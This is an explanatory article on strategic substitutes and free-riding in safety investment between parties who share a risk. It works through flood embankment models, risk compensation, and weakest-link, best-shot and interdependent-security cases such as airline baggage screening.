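# Strategic Substitutes in Safety Investment: When One Party's Safety Effort Leads Others to Free-Ride

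## Safety as a good that separate actors share

Safety investment is money or effort that makes an accident less likely. When several parties stand to lose from the same accident, one party's investment also protects the others, who may then invest less themselves. Economists call choices strategic substitutes when one party doing more makes another want to do less. The idea is part of game theory and public economics, the study of what groups and governments pay for in common, and economists have applied it to dykes, computer systems and military alliances.

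Suppose two firms have plants side by side on a low riverbank, and a flood would ruin both. Either firm can pay to raise the embankment in front of the plants, and any added height protects both equally, whichever firm paid. Each firm sets its own budget, and neither can charge the other for the work.

The embankment is a public good because protecting one person leaves no less protection for others, and nobody can withhold that protection from those who have not paid. Economists usually define public goods by these two properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains as non-rivalry and non-excludability. A firm that bolts its machines above the flood line, by contrast, has bought private safety. Its neighbour gains nothing from that and so has no reason to change its own safety effort.

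When one firm raises the embankment, the other benefits without contributing. This side effect on an outsider is a positive externality (pollution is the standard example of a negative one). Externalities matter because a buyer that considers only its own costs and benefits ignores them. Positive externalities also make free-riding possible, which means contributing less than one would alone because others supply the benefit.

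### The standard model

A small model lets us calculate the shortfall in safety. The first firm makes effort x and the second makes effort y. The probability of the flood is exp(-(x+y)), where exp is the exponential function, so the flood is certain if neither firm makes any effort. Each unit of effort, from either firm, multiplies the probability by 0.37, so one unit lowers it to 37%, two to 14% and three to 5%. The flood costs each firm L = 100, and a unit of effort costs c = 1.

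The model measures effort in units that each have the same protective effect, however many metres or hours it takes to produce one. These units translate fairly naturally to river and sea defences. After the flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the mathematician David van Dantzig, in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), worked out how high the country should build its dykes. An exponential curve approximates the distribution of water levels on the Dutch coast, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a teaching text on the problem. On such a curve, raising a dyke by a certain fixed height always cuts the chance of overtopping by the same factor, so that height could count as one unit of effort. Nobody has such a conversion for most other kinds of safety, and the model is an illustration, not a forecast of any real risk.

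Suppose first that only one firm stands on the river. Its expected bill is its expected loss plus what it spends:

100 · exp(-x) + x

A little more effort costs 1 per unit and reduces the expected loss at the rate 100 · exp(-x). The firm gains by buying more as long as that rate exceeds 1, and stops when the two are equal:

100 · exp(-x) = 1, so exp(-x) = 1/100, so x = ln 100 = 4.61

The firm buys 4.61 units, which leaves a flood risk of 1%. Its total cost is 5.61, made up of 4.61 in spending and 1 in expected loss. Cutting the risk to 0.1% would cost another 2.30 and reduce the expected loss by only 0.90.

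### Two firms and one embankment

Now the second firm builds its plant. The first firm's bill becomes 100 · exp(-(x+y)) + x. It pays for x only, and y is out of its hands. The same reasoning as before tells it to stop when 100 · exp(-(x+y)) = 1, that is, when the two efforts together reach 4.61. What it should buy itself therefore depends on what its neighbour has bought. This is its best response, the effort that serves a party best given the efforts of the others:

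b(y) = 4.61 - y, or zero if y is already above 4.61

The firm wants 3.61 units if its neighbour supplies 1, and 1.61 if its neighbour supplies 3. The second firm responds to x in the same way.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts in which no firm would gain by changing its own effort alone. Here both firms want the same total, 4.61 units, and every split of that total between them is an equilibrium. They may buy 2.30 units each, or one may buy everything and the other nothing. The risk is 1% in every case, but the model does not determine how two identical firms divide the effort.

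So adding a second firm, with its own budget and just as much to lose, does not increase the protection. It only means that at least one firm spends less than it would have alone. In the even split, each firm does half of what it would have done alone. This is free-riding by the definition above, even though both firms contribute and neither is behaving badly by ordinary standards.

How much embankment would suit the two firms best? The joint optimum is the set of efforts that minimises the parties' losses and costs added together. One flood now costs 200, so the combined bill is 200 · exp(-(x+y)) + x + y, and the stopping rule changes to match:

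200 · exp(-(x+y)) = 1, so x + y = ln 200 = 5.30

The risk at that point is 0.5%. Acting separately, the firms stop 0.69 units short and accept twice the risk they would choose together.

A single small purchase shows why. Suppose the firms have reached 4.61 units and one of them considers adding another 0.1 at a cost of 0.100. The risk would fall from 1% to about 0.905%, saving that firm 0.095. This is slightly less than the cost, so the firm declines. But the purchase would also have saved its neighbour 0.095. Together the firms miss a benefit of 0.190 that would have cost only 0.100, because the firm making the decision ignored its neighbour's saving.

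Understanding this problem does not solve it. Suppose the firms agree on the joint optimum and each promises 2.65 units, at a cost of 3.15 each. If the first firm trusts the promise, its best response is to provide only 1.96 units, which lowers its own cost to 2.96 and raises the other firm's to 3.65. The other firm can work this out too, so without something to hold them to the promise, they return to a total of 4.61 units.

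The same shortfall in effort arises outside the flood example and without the exponential curve. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian analysed programmers and system administrators whose combined efforts keep a computer system running. He assumed only that the chance of success rises with total effort and that each further bit of effort adds less than the last. These assumptions are enough for total effort in equilibrium to fall short of the optimum. The size of the gap does depend on the curve. If the risk fell more slowly, say as 1/(1 + x + y), the same two firms would leave a risk of 10% acting separately and 7.1% acting together, a ratio of 1.4 compared with 2 in the standard model.

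### From two parties to many

With n identical parties the algebra hardly changes. Each one, looking after itself, wants total effort to rise until L times the risk equals c. Together they would want it to rise until nL times the risk equals c. Hence, provided L is greater than c:

equilibrium risk = c/L, and risk at the joint optimum = c/(nL)

When n parties act separately, the risk is n times the optimal level. The equilibrium risk does not depend on n, and Varian proves more generally that as identical parties join, total effort in equilibrium stays the same while the optimal total rises. In the table below, the bill is everyone's expected loss plus everyone's spending.

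| Parties | Total effort, separately | Risk, separately | Total effort, jointly | Risk, jointly | Bill, separately | Bill, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1% | 4.61 | 1% | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 1% | 5.30 | 0.5% | 6.61 | 6.30 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1% | 6.91 | 0.1% | 14.61 | 7.91 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% | 9.21 | 0.01% | 104.61 | 10.21 |

Two parties run double the optimal risk, but their combined bill for safety and expected losses is only about 5% higher than it need be, because the extra safety they forgo would have cost money. With ten parties the bill is nearly twice as high as it need be, and with a hundred it is ten times as high. A hundred firms together face an expected flood loss of 100, although another 4.61 units of embankment would have made the flood a hundred times less likely.

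The joint optimum also counts only the losses of the parties who make the decisions. Suppose households behind the same embankment stood to lose a further 800 and had no say. Including their losses would raise the optimum to ln 1000 = 6.91 units, with a risk of 0.1%, but two firms in full agreement would still stop at 5.30 units.

The modern form of the argument goes back to the economists Paul Samuelson and Mancur Olson. Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) stated the conditions for an optimal supply of what he called collective consumption goods. In *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, he summarised his result as showing that no decentralised market or voting mechanism could attain that optimum. Daniel Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that people can hide how much they value such a good in the hope that others will pay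 for it. Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) extended the reasoning from governments to groups of every kind. A member who receives only a fraction of the group's gain stops contributing when that fraction equals the cost of doing more, even if the whole gain would still exceed the cost. Larger groups fall further short of the optimum because the typical member's fraction is smaller.

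Olson's fraction is 1/n in the standard model, which is where the n in the result comes from. His rule also explains why some groups produce nothing. In CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Public good games and cooperation*, four farmers can each put $10 into a shared irrigation project, and every $10 raises the yield on each of the four farms by $8. A farmer who contributes is $2 worse off for it, whatever the others do. If all four care only about money, nobody contributes, although each would gain $22 if they all did. The firms on the river do better than the farmers because the first unit a firm buys costs it 1 and saves it 63. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats the farmers' lack of production and the firms' inefficient production as two forms of one problem. Safety will often resemble the river more than the irrigation project, since a party with a lot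 to lose has reason to take the cheapest precautions regardless of who else benefits.

### What the model leaves out

Real defences are rarely pure public goods. An embankment may protect the nearer plant better than the farther one, and a taller bank needs a broader base, so the last unit costs more than the first. Hammond recounts that Samuelson, answering critics a year after his article, conceded that he had described a polar case and that most of what governments do is a blend. The model also assumes that efforts add together, and other ways of combining them can produce quite different responses.

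More seriously, the standard model leaves out that people talk to one another. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours may well agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand people could hardly manage it. Two firms on a river are in a similar position and might sign a contract. Larger groups sometimes cooperate too, as in the work CORE Econ cites by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others on farmers who share irrigation in India and Nepal, though some villages cooperate more than others. The standard model describes what happens when each party decides alone and nothing binds it to the rest, so it is a poor guide to groups like those.

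Firms on the River Don in Sheffield, England, faced something like the river case on a larger scale. The river burst its banks in 2007 and damaged hundreds of properties in the Lower Don Valley. Six years later the local chamber of commerce balloted 268 companies on whether to help pay for flood walls and gates. BBC News reported in *Lower Don Valley businesses vote yes to flood defences* that 89 of them voted, 73 in favour. The firms' share was £1.4m of a scheme then costed at £16m, with the city council and the government paying most of the rest. The vote approved a levy on business ratepayers in the area, which Sheffield City Council's *Sheffield Lower Don Valley Flood Defence Project* describes as enforceable under an Act of 2003, so a company that had ignored the ballot could not free-ride on those that had voted yes.

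## What makes safety efforts strategic substitutes

In the standard model, a firm buys one less unit of embankment for every unit its neighbour buys. Under other assumptions about risk and cost, the firm may cut back by less, keep its effort the same, or do more. Economists tell these cases apart with a test they first developed for competing sellers.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the others. They asked how a firm's move in one market changes what its rivals do in another, for instance when producing more of one product makes a second product more expensive to make. The answer depends on the rivals' marginal profit, the extra profit from competing a little harder by lowering the price or raising output. The firms'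 choices are strategic substitutes if harder competition by one firm lowers the others' marginal profit, so that they ease off, and strategic complements if it raises their marginal profit, so that they compete harder too.

Suppose two quarries sell gravel at a price of 100 minus their combined output, and digging costs nothing. If the first sells q and the second sells r, the first earns q · (100 - q - r), and selling a little more adds 100 - 2q - r per unit to its profit. Each extra unit from the second quarry lowers that figure by 1. The first quarry's best output is (100 - r)/2, so it sells half a unit less for each unit the second one adds. The definition depends only on this drop in the profit from selling a little more, although the second quarry's gravel also reduces the first one's total profit.

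### The test for safety

For safety, the relevant quantity is the risk that a party's next unit of effort removes. Let p(x,y) be the probability of the disaster when the first firm makes effort x and the second makes effort y, and let c(x) be the cost of effort x. The first firm's expected cost is then p(x,y) · L + c(x).

Let p_x be the rate at which the probability changes as x rises. This rate is negative because effort lowers the risk, so a little more effort saves the firm -p_x · L per unit. Let p_xy be the rate at which p_x changes as the other firm's effort y rises. If p_xy is positive, more effort by the second firm moves p_x closer to zero, so the first firm's next unit of effort removes less risk and the efforts are strategic substitutes. If p_xy is negative, the next unit removes more risk and the efforts are strategic complements. If p_xy is zero, the first firm has no reason to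 change its effort when the second firm does.

In the standard model, p_xy equals exp(-(x+y)), which is always positive. If the neighbour has supplied nothing, the first firm's first unit cuts the flood risk from 100% to 37%, a drop of 63 percentage points. If the neighbour has supplied one unit, the firm's first unit cuts the risk from 37% to 14%, a drop of 23 points. If the neighbour has supplied three, the drop is about 3 points.

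For two precautions, one belonging to each party, this comparison can be made without calculus from four numbers: the risk with neither precaution, with each one alone, and with both. If the first precaution removes less risk when the second is in place, the two are substitutes. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) applies the same reasoning to vaccination and security software. In both cases, the more that others on a network protect themselves, the less each remaining member gains by doing so.

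The other party's effort can lower my risk or raise it. Battiston and Menegatti (2023), in *Interaction in prevention*, point out that a fire prevention system in one factory makes neighbouring factories safer, whereas a burglar alarm may send the burglar next door. These examples differ in the sign of p_y, the effect of the other's effort on my risk. The test for substitutes uses the sign of p_xy, the effect of the other's effort on what mine can achieve, and neither sign determines the other.

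### How large the cutback is

The sign of p_xy gives the direction of the response. Its size follows from the rule that a firm stops buying safety when the next unit saves exactly what it costs:

-p_x(x,y) · L = c'(x)

Here c'(x) is the cost of the next unit. Now let the second firm raise its effort by a small amount dy, and let the first firm change its own by dx so that the two sides are equal again. Write p_xx for the rate at which p_x changes as the firm's own effort rises, and c'' for the rate at which the cost of the next unit rises. The changes on the two sides must match:

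-(p_xx · dx + p_xy · dy) · L = c'' · dx

Collecting the dx terms and dividing by dy gives the slope of the best response:

b'(y) = dx/dy = -p_xy · L / (p_xx · L + c'')

The numerator, p_xy · L, is the money value that the firm's next unit loses for each unit the neighbour adds. This loss gives the firm a reason to cut back, and the denominator determines how far. Its first term, p_xx · L, measures diminishing returns: as the firm does less, the next unit becomes more valuable again. The second term, c'', measures how much cheaper the next unit becomes as the firm does less. The sum of the two terms must be positive, since otherwise the firm's bill would not have been at its lowest before the neighbour's change.

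When a neighbour adds a unit of safety effort, the firm's last unit becomes worth less than it costs, so the firm drops it. As the firm cuts back, its last remaining unit becomes more valuable, cheaper, or both, and the firm stops when value and cost are equal again. The more each dropped unit narrows the gap between them, the smaller the total cut. The offset is the amount one party cuts for each unit the other adds, which is the slope of the firm's response to its neighbour's effort with the sign reversed.

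For summed effort, where risk depends only on the total x + y, the formula becomes simpler. A unit from either firm has the same effect, so p_xx and p_xy are the same number. Call it P'':

b'(y) = -P'' · L / (P'' · L + c'')

Suppose that each further unit of total effort removes less risk than the last, so that P'' is positive, and that the cost of the next unit does not fall as a firm buys more, so that c'' is zero or positive. The bottom of the fraction is then at least as large as the top, and the slope lies between -1 and 0. When the neighbour adds one unit, the firm cuts at most one, and total effort changes by

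1 + b'(y) = c'' / (P'' · L + c'')

which is never negative. The firm's response can cancel its neighbour's addition, but it cannot leave the two of them less safe than before. The assumption about cost matters here. If a firm gets a discount for buying in bulk, c'' is negative, and the firm may cut by more than its neighbour added. Total effort would then fall and the extra safety would backfire.

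### Two cost curves compared

In the standard model, cost is linear, so every unit costs 1 and c'' is zero. The slope is then -1, meaning each firm cuts one unit for every unit the other adds, which is why the two firms' total was always 4.61 units.

Now suppose that effort x costs x²/2, so that the next unit costs x. The first precautions are nearly free and later ones cost more and more. The firm stops when

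100 · exp(-(x+y)) = x

At that point, P'' · L = 100 · exp(-(x+y)) = x and c'' = 1, so the slope is -x/(1+x), which is always greater than -1. The table shows how much effort one firm chooses at each level of its neighbour's effort.

| Neighbour's effort | Own effort, linear cost | Total, linear cost | Own effort, quadratic cost | Total, quadratic cost | Risk, quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
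| 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 3.61 | 4.61 | 2.64 | 3.64 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.61 | 4.61 | 1.94 | 3.94 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 1.32 | 4.32 | 1.3% |

With quadratic cost, the firm offsets about 0.75 of the neighbour's first unit of safety effort by cutting its own, then 0.7 of the second and 0.6 of the third. The offset shrinks because the precautions left after each cut are cheaper, so the firm gains less by dropping them.

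Rising marginal costs also determine how the firms divide the work, which linear costs left open. In the only equilibrium, each firm buys 1.96 units and the flood risk is 1.96%. Suppose a lender then makes the first firm add one more unit. If the second firm did not react, the risk would fall to 0.72%. But its best response is to cut its own effort from 1.96 to 1.34, so the risk falls only to 1.34%. The second firm cancels 0.62 of the added unit, but only half of the expected improvement is lost, because each further increase in effort reduces risk by less than the one before.

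Both versions assume that the firms care only about their expected costs. Battiston and Menegatti allow for risk aversion, which adds a second effect. A risk-averse party feels the cost of prevention most if the disaster happens anyway, because it then bears the loss from the disaster too. When somebody else's effort makes the disaster less likely, spending on prevention is less of a burden on average, which gives the party a reason to do more. A positive p_xy is therefore not quite enough to establish that efforts are substitutes, because this effect could in principle outweigh it.

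For face masks, Battiston and Menegatti found that risk aversion is far too weak to outweigh the push towards less effort. They assumed that if one mask lets through 40% of the droplets, two let through 16%, so protection depends on summed effort and the share let through falls exponentially, much as in the embankment example. For such a mask, and with the infection risks they considered, the push towards less effort in their formula is at least 0.67, while the opposing push from risk aversion is no more than about 0.01 on the same scale, so one person's mask weakens another's reason to wear one.

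### Undersupply and response

A shortage of safety arises because each firm ignores what its effort is worth to the other, and this happens whichever way the best response slopes. The shortage therefore doesn't show that the firms are cutting back in response to each other, though sometimes they are. With quadratic cost, for example, their efforts are substitutes, and each firm chooses 1.96 units when the two would jointly choose 2.24 each.

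In an example from Hoy and Polborn (2014), *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, people take far too little care but don't respond to each other's care at all. In a large population, each person's chance of falling ill is 0.4, minus 0.3 times their own level of care, minus 0.7 times everyone else's average care. Illness costs 10, and a level of care x costs 5x². One more unit of a person's own care saves 0.3 · 10 = 3, however careful the others are. Everyone therefore chooses a level of 0.3, where the next unit costs 3. The risk of illness is then 10%, and each person's expected total cost is 1.45. If everyone chose 0.4 instead, the disease would disappear and the cost would fall to 0.80. Nobody has a reason to do less when others do more, because p_xy is zero.

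Parties can also underinvest in safety when their efforts are complements. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, describe earlier models by Howard Kunreuther and his co-workers in which one party's protection makes another's more worthwhile, yet the parties still invest too little. Battiston and Menegatti prove a more general result for two identical parties whose efforts protect each other. If there is a single joint optimum, both do less than that optimum in any equilibrium, whether each party's best response rises or falls with the other's effort. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) similarly finds that security investment in computer networks is always inefficient.

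The difference matters to a government or an insurer that wants more safety. A shortage of safety effort is a reason to raise it, but doesn't show how the other parties will respond when one party does more. They will do less if efforts are substitutes, which offsets some of the gain, and more if efforts are complements, which adds to it.

### Free-riding without a response

Free-riding can occur without strategic substitutes, as in the irrigation project that CORE Econ uses to teach public goods. A farmer loses the same $2 by contributing whether or not the others pay. His best response is therefore always to contribute nothing, so it doesn't fall as the others contribute more, as it would with strategic substitutes.

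*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) gives the general condition for a game in which each dollar contributed returns λ dollars to each of n players. If λ is between 1/n and 1, the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses, so contributing nothing is best whatever the others do. For the four farmers, λ is 0.8, because every $10 paid in returns $8 to each of them. If λ were 1 or more, each farmer would have reason to contribute everything, whatever the others did. Economists call the farmers free-riders because they would benefit from a project that others paid for, although a farmer alone on the canal would not contribute either.

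The harvest rises in a straight line with contributions, so every dollar adds the same amount and no contribution makes the next one less useful. Safety rarely works like that, since a risk that has already fallen to 1% has little further to fall. With constant returns, a farmer who stops paying when his neighbours start must have some motive other than his own earnings. An experiment with these payoffs can show whether people contribute, but a drop in contributions would not be evidence of strategic substitutes.

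### Responding to one's own protection

A driver who speeds up because she is wearing a seat belt is showing risk compensation, a response to her own protection that can happen even when no one else is on the road. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that American safety rules had lowered the cost of an accident to drivers, who then took more risks. In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled finding that the 1966 rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, leaving the number of drivers killed unchanged. He also called the work primitive and said he would tell a student to redo it. By his account, his critics accept that drivers respond but dispute how much. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some extra risk-taking, but the direct protection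 from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it.

In the standard model, risk compensation is a response to a change in L. Suppose a firm moves half its machines upstairs, so that a flood would cost it 50 instead of 100. The total amount of embankment it wants falls from ln 100 = 4.61 units to ln 50 = 3.91. This happens without any action by the neighbour, so the slope b'(y) is not involved.

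Hoy and Polborn, who call risk compensation offsetting behaviour, use separate terms for how a new safety technology changes a person's reason to take care and how other people's care changes it. In their disease example, other people's care has no effect on anyone's choice. If a better treatment reduces the loss from illness from 10 to 9, everyone lowers their level of care from 0.30 to 0.27, the risk of illness rises from 10% to 13%, and each person's total expected loss, including the effort of taking care, rises from 1.45 to 1.53. The treatment leaves everyone worse off even though it is free and nobody is responding to anyone else's care, because each person gains from being less careful but loses more from everyone else being less careful.

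Better protection can make people more or less careful. Hoy and Polborn show that reducing the loss from an accident always weakens the reason for care, but that technologies which reduce the chance of an accident can strengthen or weaken it. Good brakes may give a driver more reason to watch the road, because a driver who spots a hazard can do more about it. Rumble strips at the edge of a motorway wake a driver who drifts, so rest breaks seem less necessary.

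### Substitutes in the shopper's sense

The word "substitutes" has an older use in the theory of demand, where two goods are substitutes if a higher price for one makes people buy more of the other, as with butter and margarine. Strategic substitutability is a relation between the choices of separate parties rather than between goods. Firms whose goods are substitutes in demand can make choices that are strategic complements, the opposite of strategic substitutes.

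Suppose two brands of margarine each sell 100 - 2s + r packs, where s is the brand's own price and r is its rival's. The brands are substitutes for the shopper, since a higher price for one raises sales of the other. If production costs nothing, a brand earns most by charging (100 + r)/4. It raises its price by 1 when its rival raises its price by 4, so the prices are strategic complements even though the products are substitutes. Bulow and colleagues stress that strategic substitutes and strategic complements can each occur whether firms compete on price or on quantity.

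Insurance and protection can also be substitutes in the older sense of the word, where a buyer who has more of one good wants less of another. Lohse and colleagues find that when people can buy insurance against a loss, they provide less of the public protection against it. An insured household has less to lose from a burglary and less reason to pay for a police patrol. It would make this trade-off even if its neighbours never changed their own purchases.

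### Do people calculate best responses?

Few people calculate how much a mask would lower their risk before deciding whether to wear one, and a company may base its safety budget more on last year's figure than on an estimate of its neighbour's. A theory that assumes people choose their best response to others' safety efforts may therefore seem to have little to do with real behaviour.

Efforts are strategic substitutes if one party's effort reduces what another gains from doing more, even if no one has measured the reduction. A plant manager who puts off raising an embankment because it already looks high is moving in the direction the theory predicts. Battiston and Menegatti make the same point about masks, noting that people may become less careful as their surroundings become safer, without any explicit strategic reasoning.

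Small adjustments of this kind can even lead to the equilibrium when players take turns adjusting to what the others are currently doing. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (2026) recounts an earlier proof of this for a large class of games with strategic substitutes, and its examples include neighbours who heat adjoining flats.

The two firms with quadratic costs behave this way. The first, alone on the river, buys 3.39 units. The second arrives, sees the embankment and buys 1.11. With the second firm's help, the first cuts its effort to 2.55. The second then raises its effort to 1.59, and the first cuts back again to 2.22. The adjustments shrink until each firm supplies 1.96. Neither has to predict what the other will do or know what the other stands to lose.

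That answer defends the definition better than it defends predictions of behaviour, because people may follow rules that don't depend on the incentive. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, study players who use maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An influential argument, which they trace to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, holds that competition eliminates anyone who does not act as if maximising. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which maximin players do better against each other than players who follow equilibrium strategies do, so competition need not eliminate them.

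In the standard model with linear cost, the worst case for a firm is a neighbour who does nothing. A maximin firm therefore buys 4.61 units whatever its neighbour does. Two such firms would buy 9.21 units between them, more than the joint optimum of 5.30, and either could lower its own bill from 4.62 to 1 by buying nothing. Their efforts are still strategic substitutes because each firm has an incentive to cut back, even though neither acts on it.

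## How efforts combine decides the direction of the response

The standard model produces free-riding because it adds the two firms' efforts together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of what each member provides, although other rules matter in practice. He compared the sum with weakest link, where only the smallest contribution counts, and best shot, where only the largest does. Varian applied the same three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences, which may depend on the total work put into a wall, on the wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied another case, independent hazards, where each party can cause the disaster by itself.

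The table shows how much effort one firm buys in each case as its neighbour's effort y rises, and the resulting risk. As before, the loss is 100 and a unit of effort costs 1.

| | Summed effort | Best shot | Weakest link | Independent hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk formula | exp(-(x+y)) | exp(-max(x,y)) | exp(-min(x,y)) | 1 - (1-exp(-x))·(1-exp(-y)) |
| y = 0 | 4.61, risk 1% | 4.61, risk 1% | 0, risk 100% | 0, risk 100% |
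| y = 1 | 3.61, risk 1% | 4.61, risk 1% | 1.00, risk 37% | 4.15, risk 38% |
| y = 2.8 | 1.81, risk 1% | 4.61, risk 1% | 2.80, risk 6.1% | 4.54, risk 7.1% |
| y = 2.9 | 1.71, risk 1% | 0, risk 5.5% | 2.90, risk 5.5% | 4.55, risk 6.5% |
| y = 4 | 0.61, risk 1% | 0, risk 1.8% | 4.00, risk 1.8% | 4.59, risk 2.8% |

### Barriers that back each other up

A single embankment is the simplest case of summed effort, but two separate barriers can follow the same formula. Suppose the first firm builds a flood gate and the second installs pumps, and the plants flood only if both fail. If the gate fails with probability exp(-x), the pumps fail with probability exp(-y), and the two fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is

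exp(-x) · exp(-y) = exp(-(x+y))

This is the standard model, with the same best response, b(y) = 4.61 - y. The gate matters only when the pumps have failed. Better pumps fail less often, so the gate's owner gains less from improving the gate.

A neighbour's effort may also protect a firm less than the firm's own effort does, as when an embankment better protects the plant nearer to it. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) models this with a weighted sum of efforts, exponential risk and linear cost. If the firm's effort is x, the neighbour's is y, and each unit of y protects the firm half as well as a unit of x, the firm's risk is exp(-(x+y/2)). The firm then cuts its own effort by half a unit for every unit the neighbour adds.

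### Best shot

Barriers no longer multiply each other's protection if the same event tests both. Suppose each firm can build a wall around the whole site, one inside the other. A flood that comes over the higher wall also comes over the lower one, so the lower wall adds no protection.

A firm then has two options worth considering. It can rely on its neighbour's wall, at an expected loss of 100 · exp(-y), or build its own to 4.61 units, at a total cost of 5.61. Relying on the neighbour is cheaper when y exceeds ln(100/5.61) = 2.88, so the firm's best response is to build 4.61 units when y is below 2.88 and nothing when y is above it.

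Because of this jump, extra safety effort by one party can raise the risk. With the neighbour's wall at 2.8 units, the firm builds its own to 4.61 and the risk is 1%. If the neighbour raises its wall to 2.9, relying on that wall costs the firm 5.50 in total, while building its own would cost 5.61. The firm therefore builds nothing, and the risk rises to 5.5%. The firm saves 0.11, but the neighbour's total cost rises from 3.80 to 8.40.

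The backfire happens only if the neighbour stops building at 2.9, perhaps because it has run out of money. If it could keep building, it would respond to the firm's withdrawal by raising its wall to 4.61, and the risk would return to 1%.

Under best shot, one firm builds 4.61 units in equilibrium and the other builds nothing. Varian accordingly treats best shot as equivalent to summed effort. With identical firms and a constant unit cost, both rules produce 4.61 units against a joint optimum of 5.30, although Hirshleifer concluded that best shot tends to make undersupply worse. A firm's response still differs between the two rules when its neighbour's effort is fixed somewhere between zero and 4.61 units, because under summed effort the firm would make up the difference.

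Each firm would also prefer the other to build the wall. Hausken (2002) found that systems with parallel safeguards often resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Two firms that cannot talk may both wait, or may both build and waste one of the walls.

### Weakest link

Now give each firm its own stretch of the embankment. The river comes through wherever the bank is lowest, so height above the neighbour's level is useless. Below that level, each unit protects the firm just as well as if it stood alone on the river, and is worth buying up to 4.61. The firm therefore matches its neighbour:

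b(y) = min(y, 4.61)

These efforts are strategic complements, and any equal pair from zero to 4.61 is an equilibrium. At zero, neither firm builds because water would still come in through the other's gap, and each expects to lose 100. At 4.61, each firm's total cost is 5.61.

The top equilibrium is also the joint optimum. Raising the whole bank by a unit costs 2 in total (1 per firm) and protects two plants, so the firms together face the same cost-benefit ratio as one firm alone. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that undersupply is milder under weakest link. Varian shows that with any number of identical parties, the best equilibrium has no undersupply.

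The firms are less certain to reach the top. In his 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer puts the equilibrium there, and he had argued earlier that a party moving first can count on the other to match it. But a firm that builds 4.61 units while its neighbour builds none has a total cost of 104.61, so a firm that doubts its neighbour will match it has a reason to hold back.

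Matching also lets the firm with less to lose hold down the other's effort. If the second firm stood to lose only 20, it would stop at ln 20 = 3.00 units and the first firm would stop there too, leaving a risk of 5%. If the firms decided jointly, they would choose 4.09 units each, and the risk would be 1.7%.

Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link model could explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. One person's failure to do their duty can undo everyone else's work and may threaten the community's survival, so people are less able to free-ride.

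### Independent hazards and tipping

Suppose each firm also runs a drain through the embankment, with a valve to keep the river out. If either valve sticks open, both plants flood. The valves fail independently, with probabilities exp(-x) and exp(-y).

Work on the first valve is useful only if the second one holds, because otherwise the plants flood anyway. The first firm's next unit therefore saves 100 · exp(-x) · (1 - exp(-y)). Setting this equal to the unit cost of 1 gives

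b(y) = ln(100 · (1 - exp(-y))), or zero if that is negative

Each firm's best response rises with its neighbour's effort, so the efforts are complements. In one equilibrium, each firm supplies about 4.60 units of effort and the risk is 2%. If they decided jointly, each would supply 5.29 units and the risk would be 1%, so the firms still supply too little effort when they decide separately. In another equilibrium, neither firm makes any effort, because neither gains by improving its own valve when the other's is certain to fail.

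At a unit cost of 1, the bad equilibrium is fragile, because slightly more than 0.01 units from one firm is enough to start both moving toward the good one. The bad equilibrium is more stable when safety costs more. At a unit cost of 20, the good equilibrium is 1.29 units each, and the dividing line between the two outcomes is 0.32. If one firm starts with 0.25 units, the other responds with 0.10, and the first then gives up. If it starts with 0.5, the other responds with 0.68, the first goes up to 0.90, and they continue to 1.29. Economists call it tipping when a change by one party, or a few, moves everyone to a different equilibrium.

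At a unit cost of 30, there is no longer an equilibrium in which either firm makes any effort. A firm alone on the river would still buy 1.20 units, but two firms that can flood each other buy none, even though both would be better off if each bought 1.69 units.

Kunreuther and Heal developed the idea with airlines that transfer baggage to each other. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen those that arrive from another carrier. In their example, an airline without screening has a 20% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in its own passengers' bags, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other doesn't, screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs, because a transferred bomb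 might have destroyed the plane anyway. The airlines therefore either both screen, at a cost of 185 each, or both go without, at an expected cost of 280 each.

The values 180 and 200 differ because the plane can be lost only once. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, screening would save 200 whatever the other airline did, and neither airline would respond to the other.

In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) give an example of tipping with three airlines. Screening costs the first two 85 each, but each would pay at most 71.25 for it when no other airline screens. The third airline passes on far more danger than they do, so if it starts to screen, the most each would pay rises to 90 and both follow. The change can also spread one airline at a time, which economists call cascading. If screening instead costs one of the two followers 95, that airline waits until both of the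 others are screening, which raises the most it would pay to 100.

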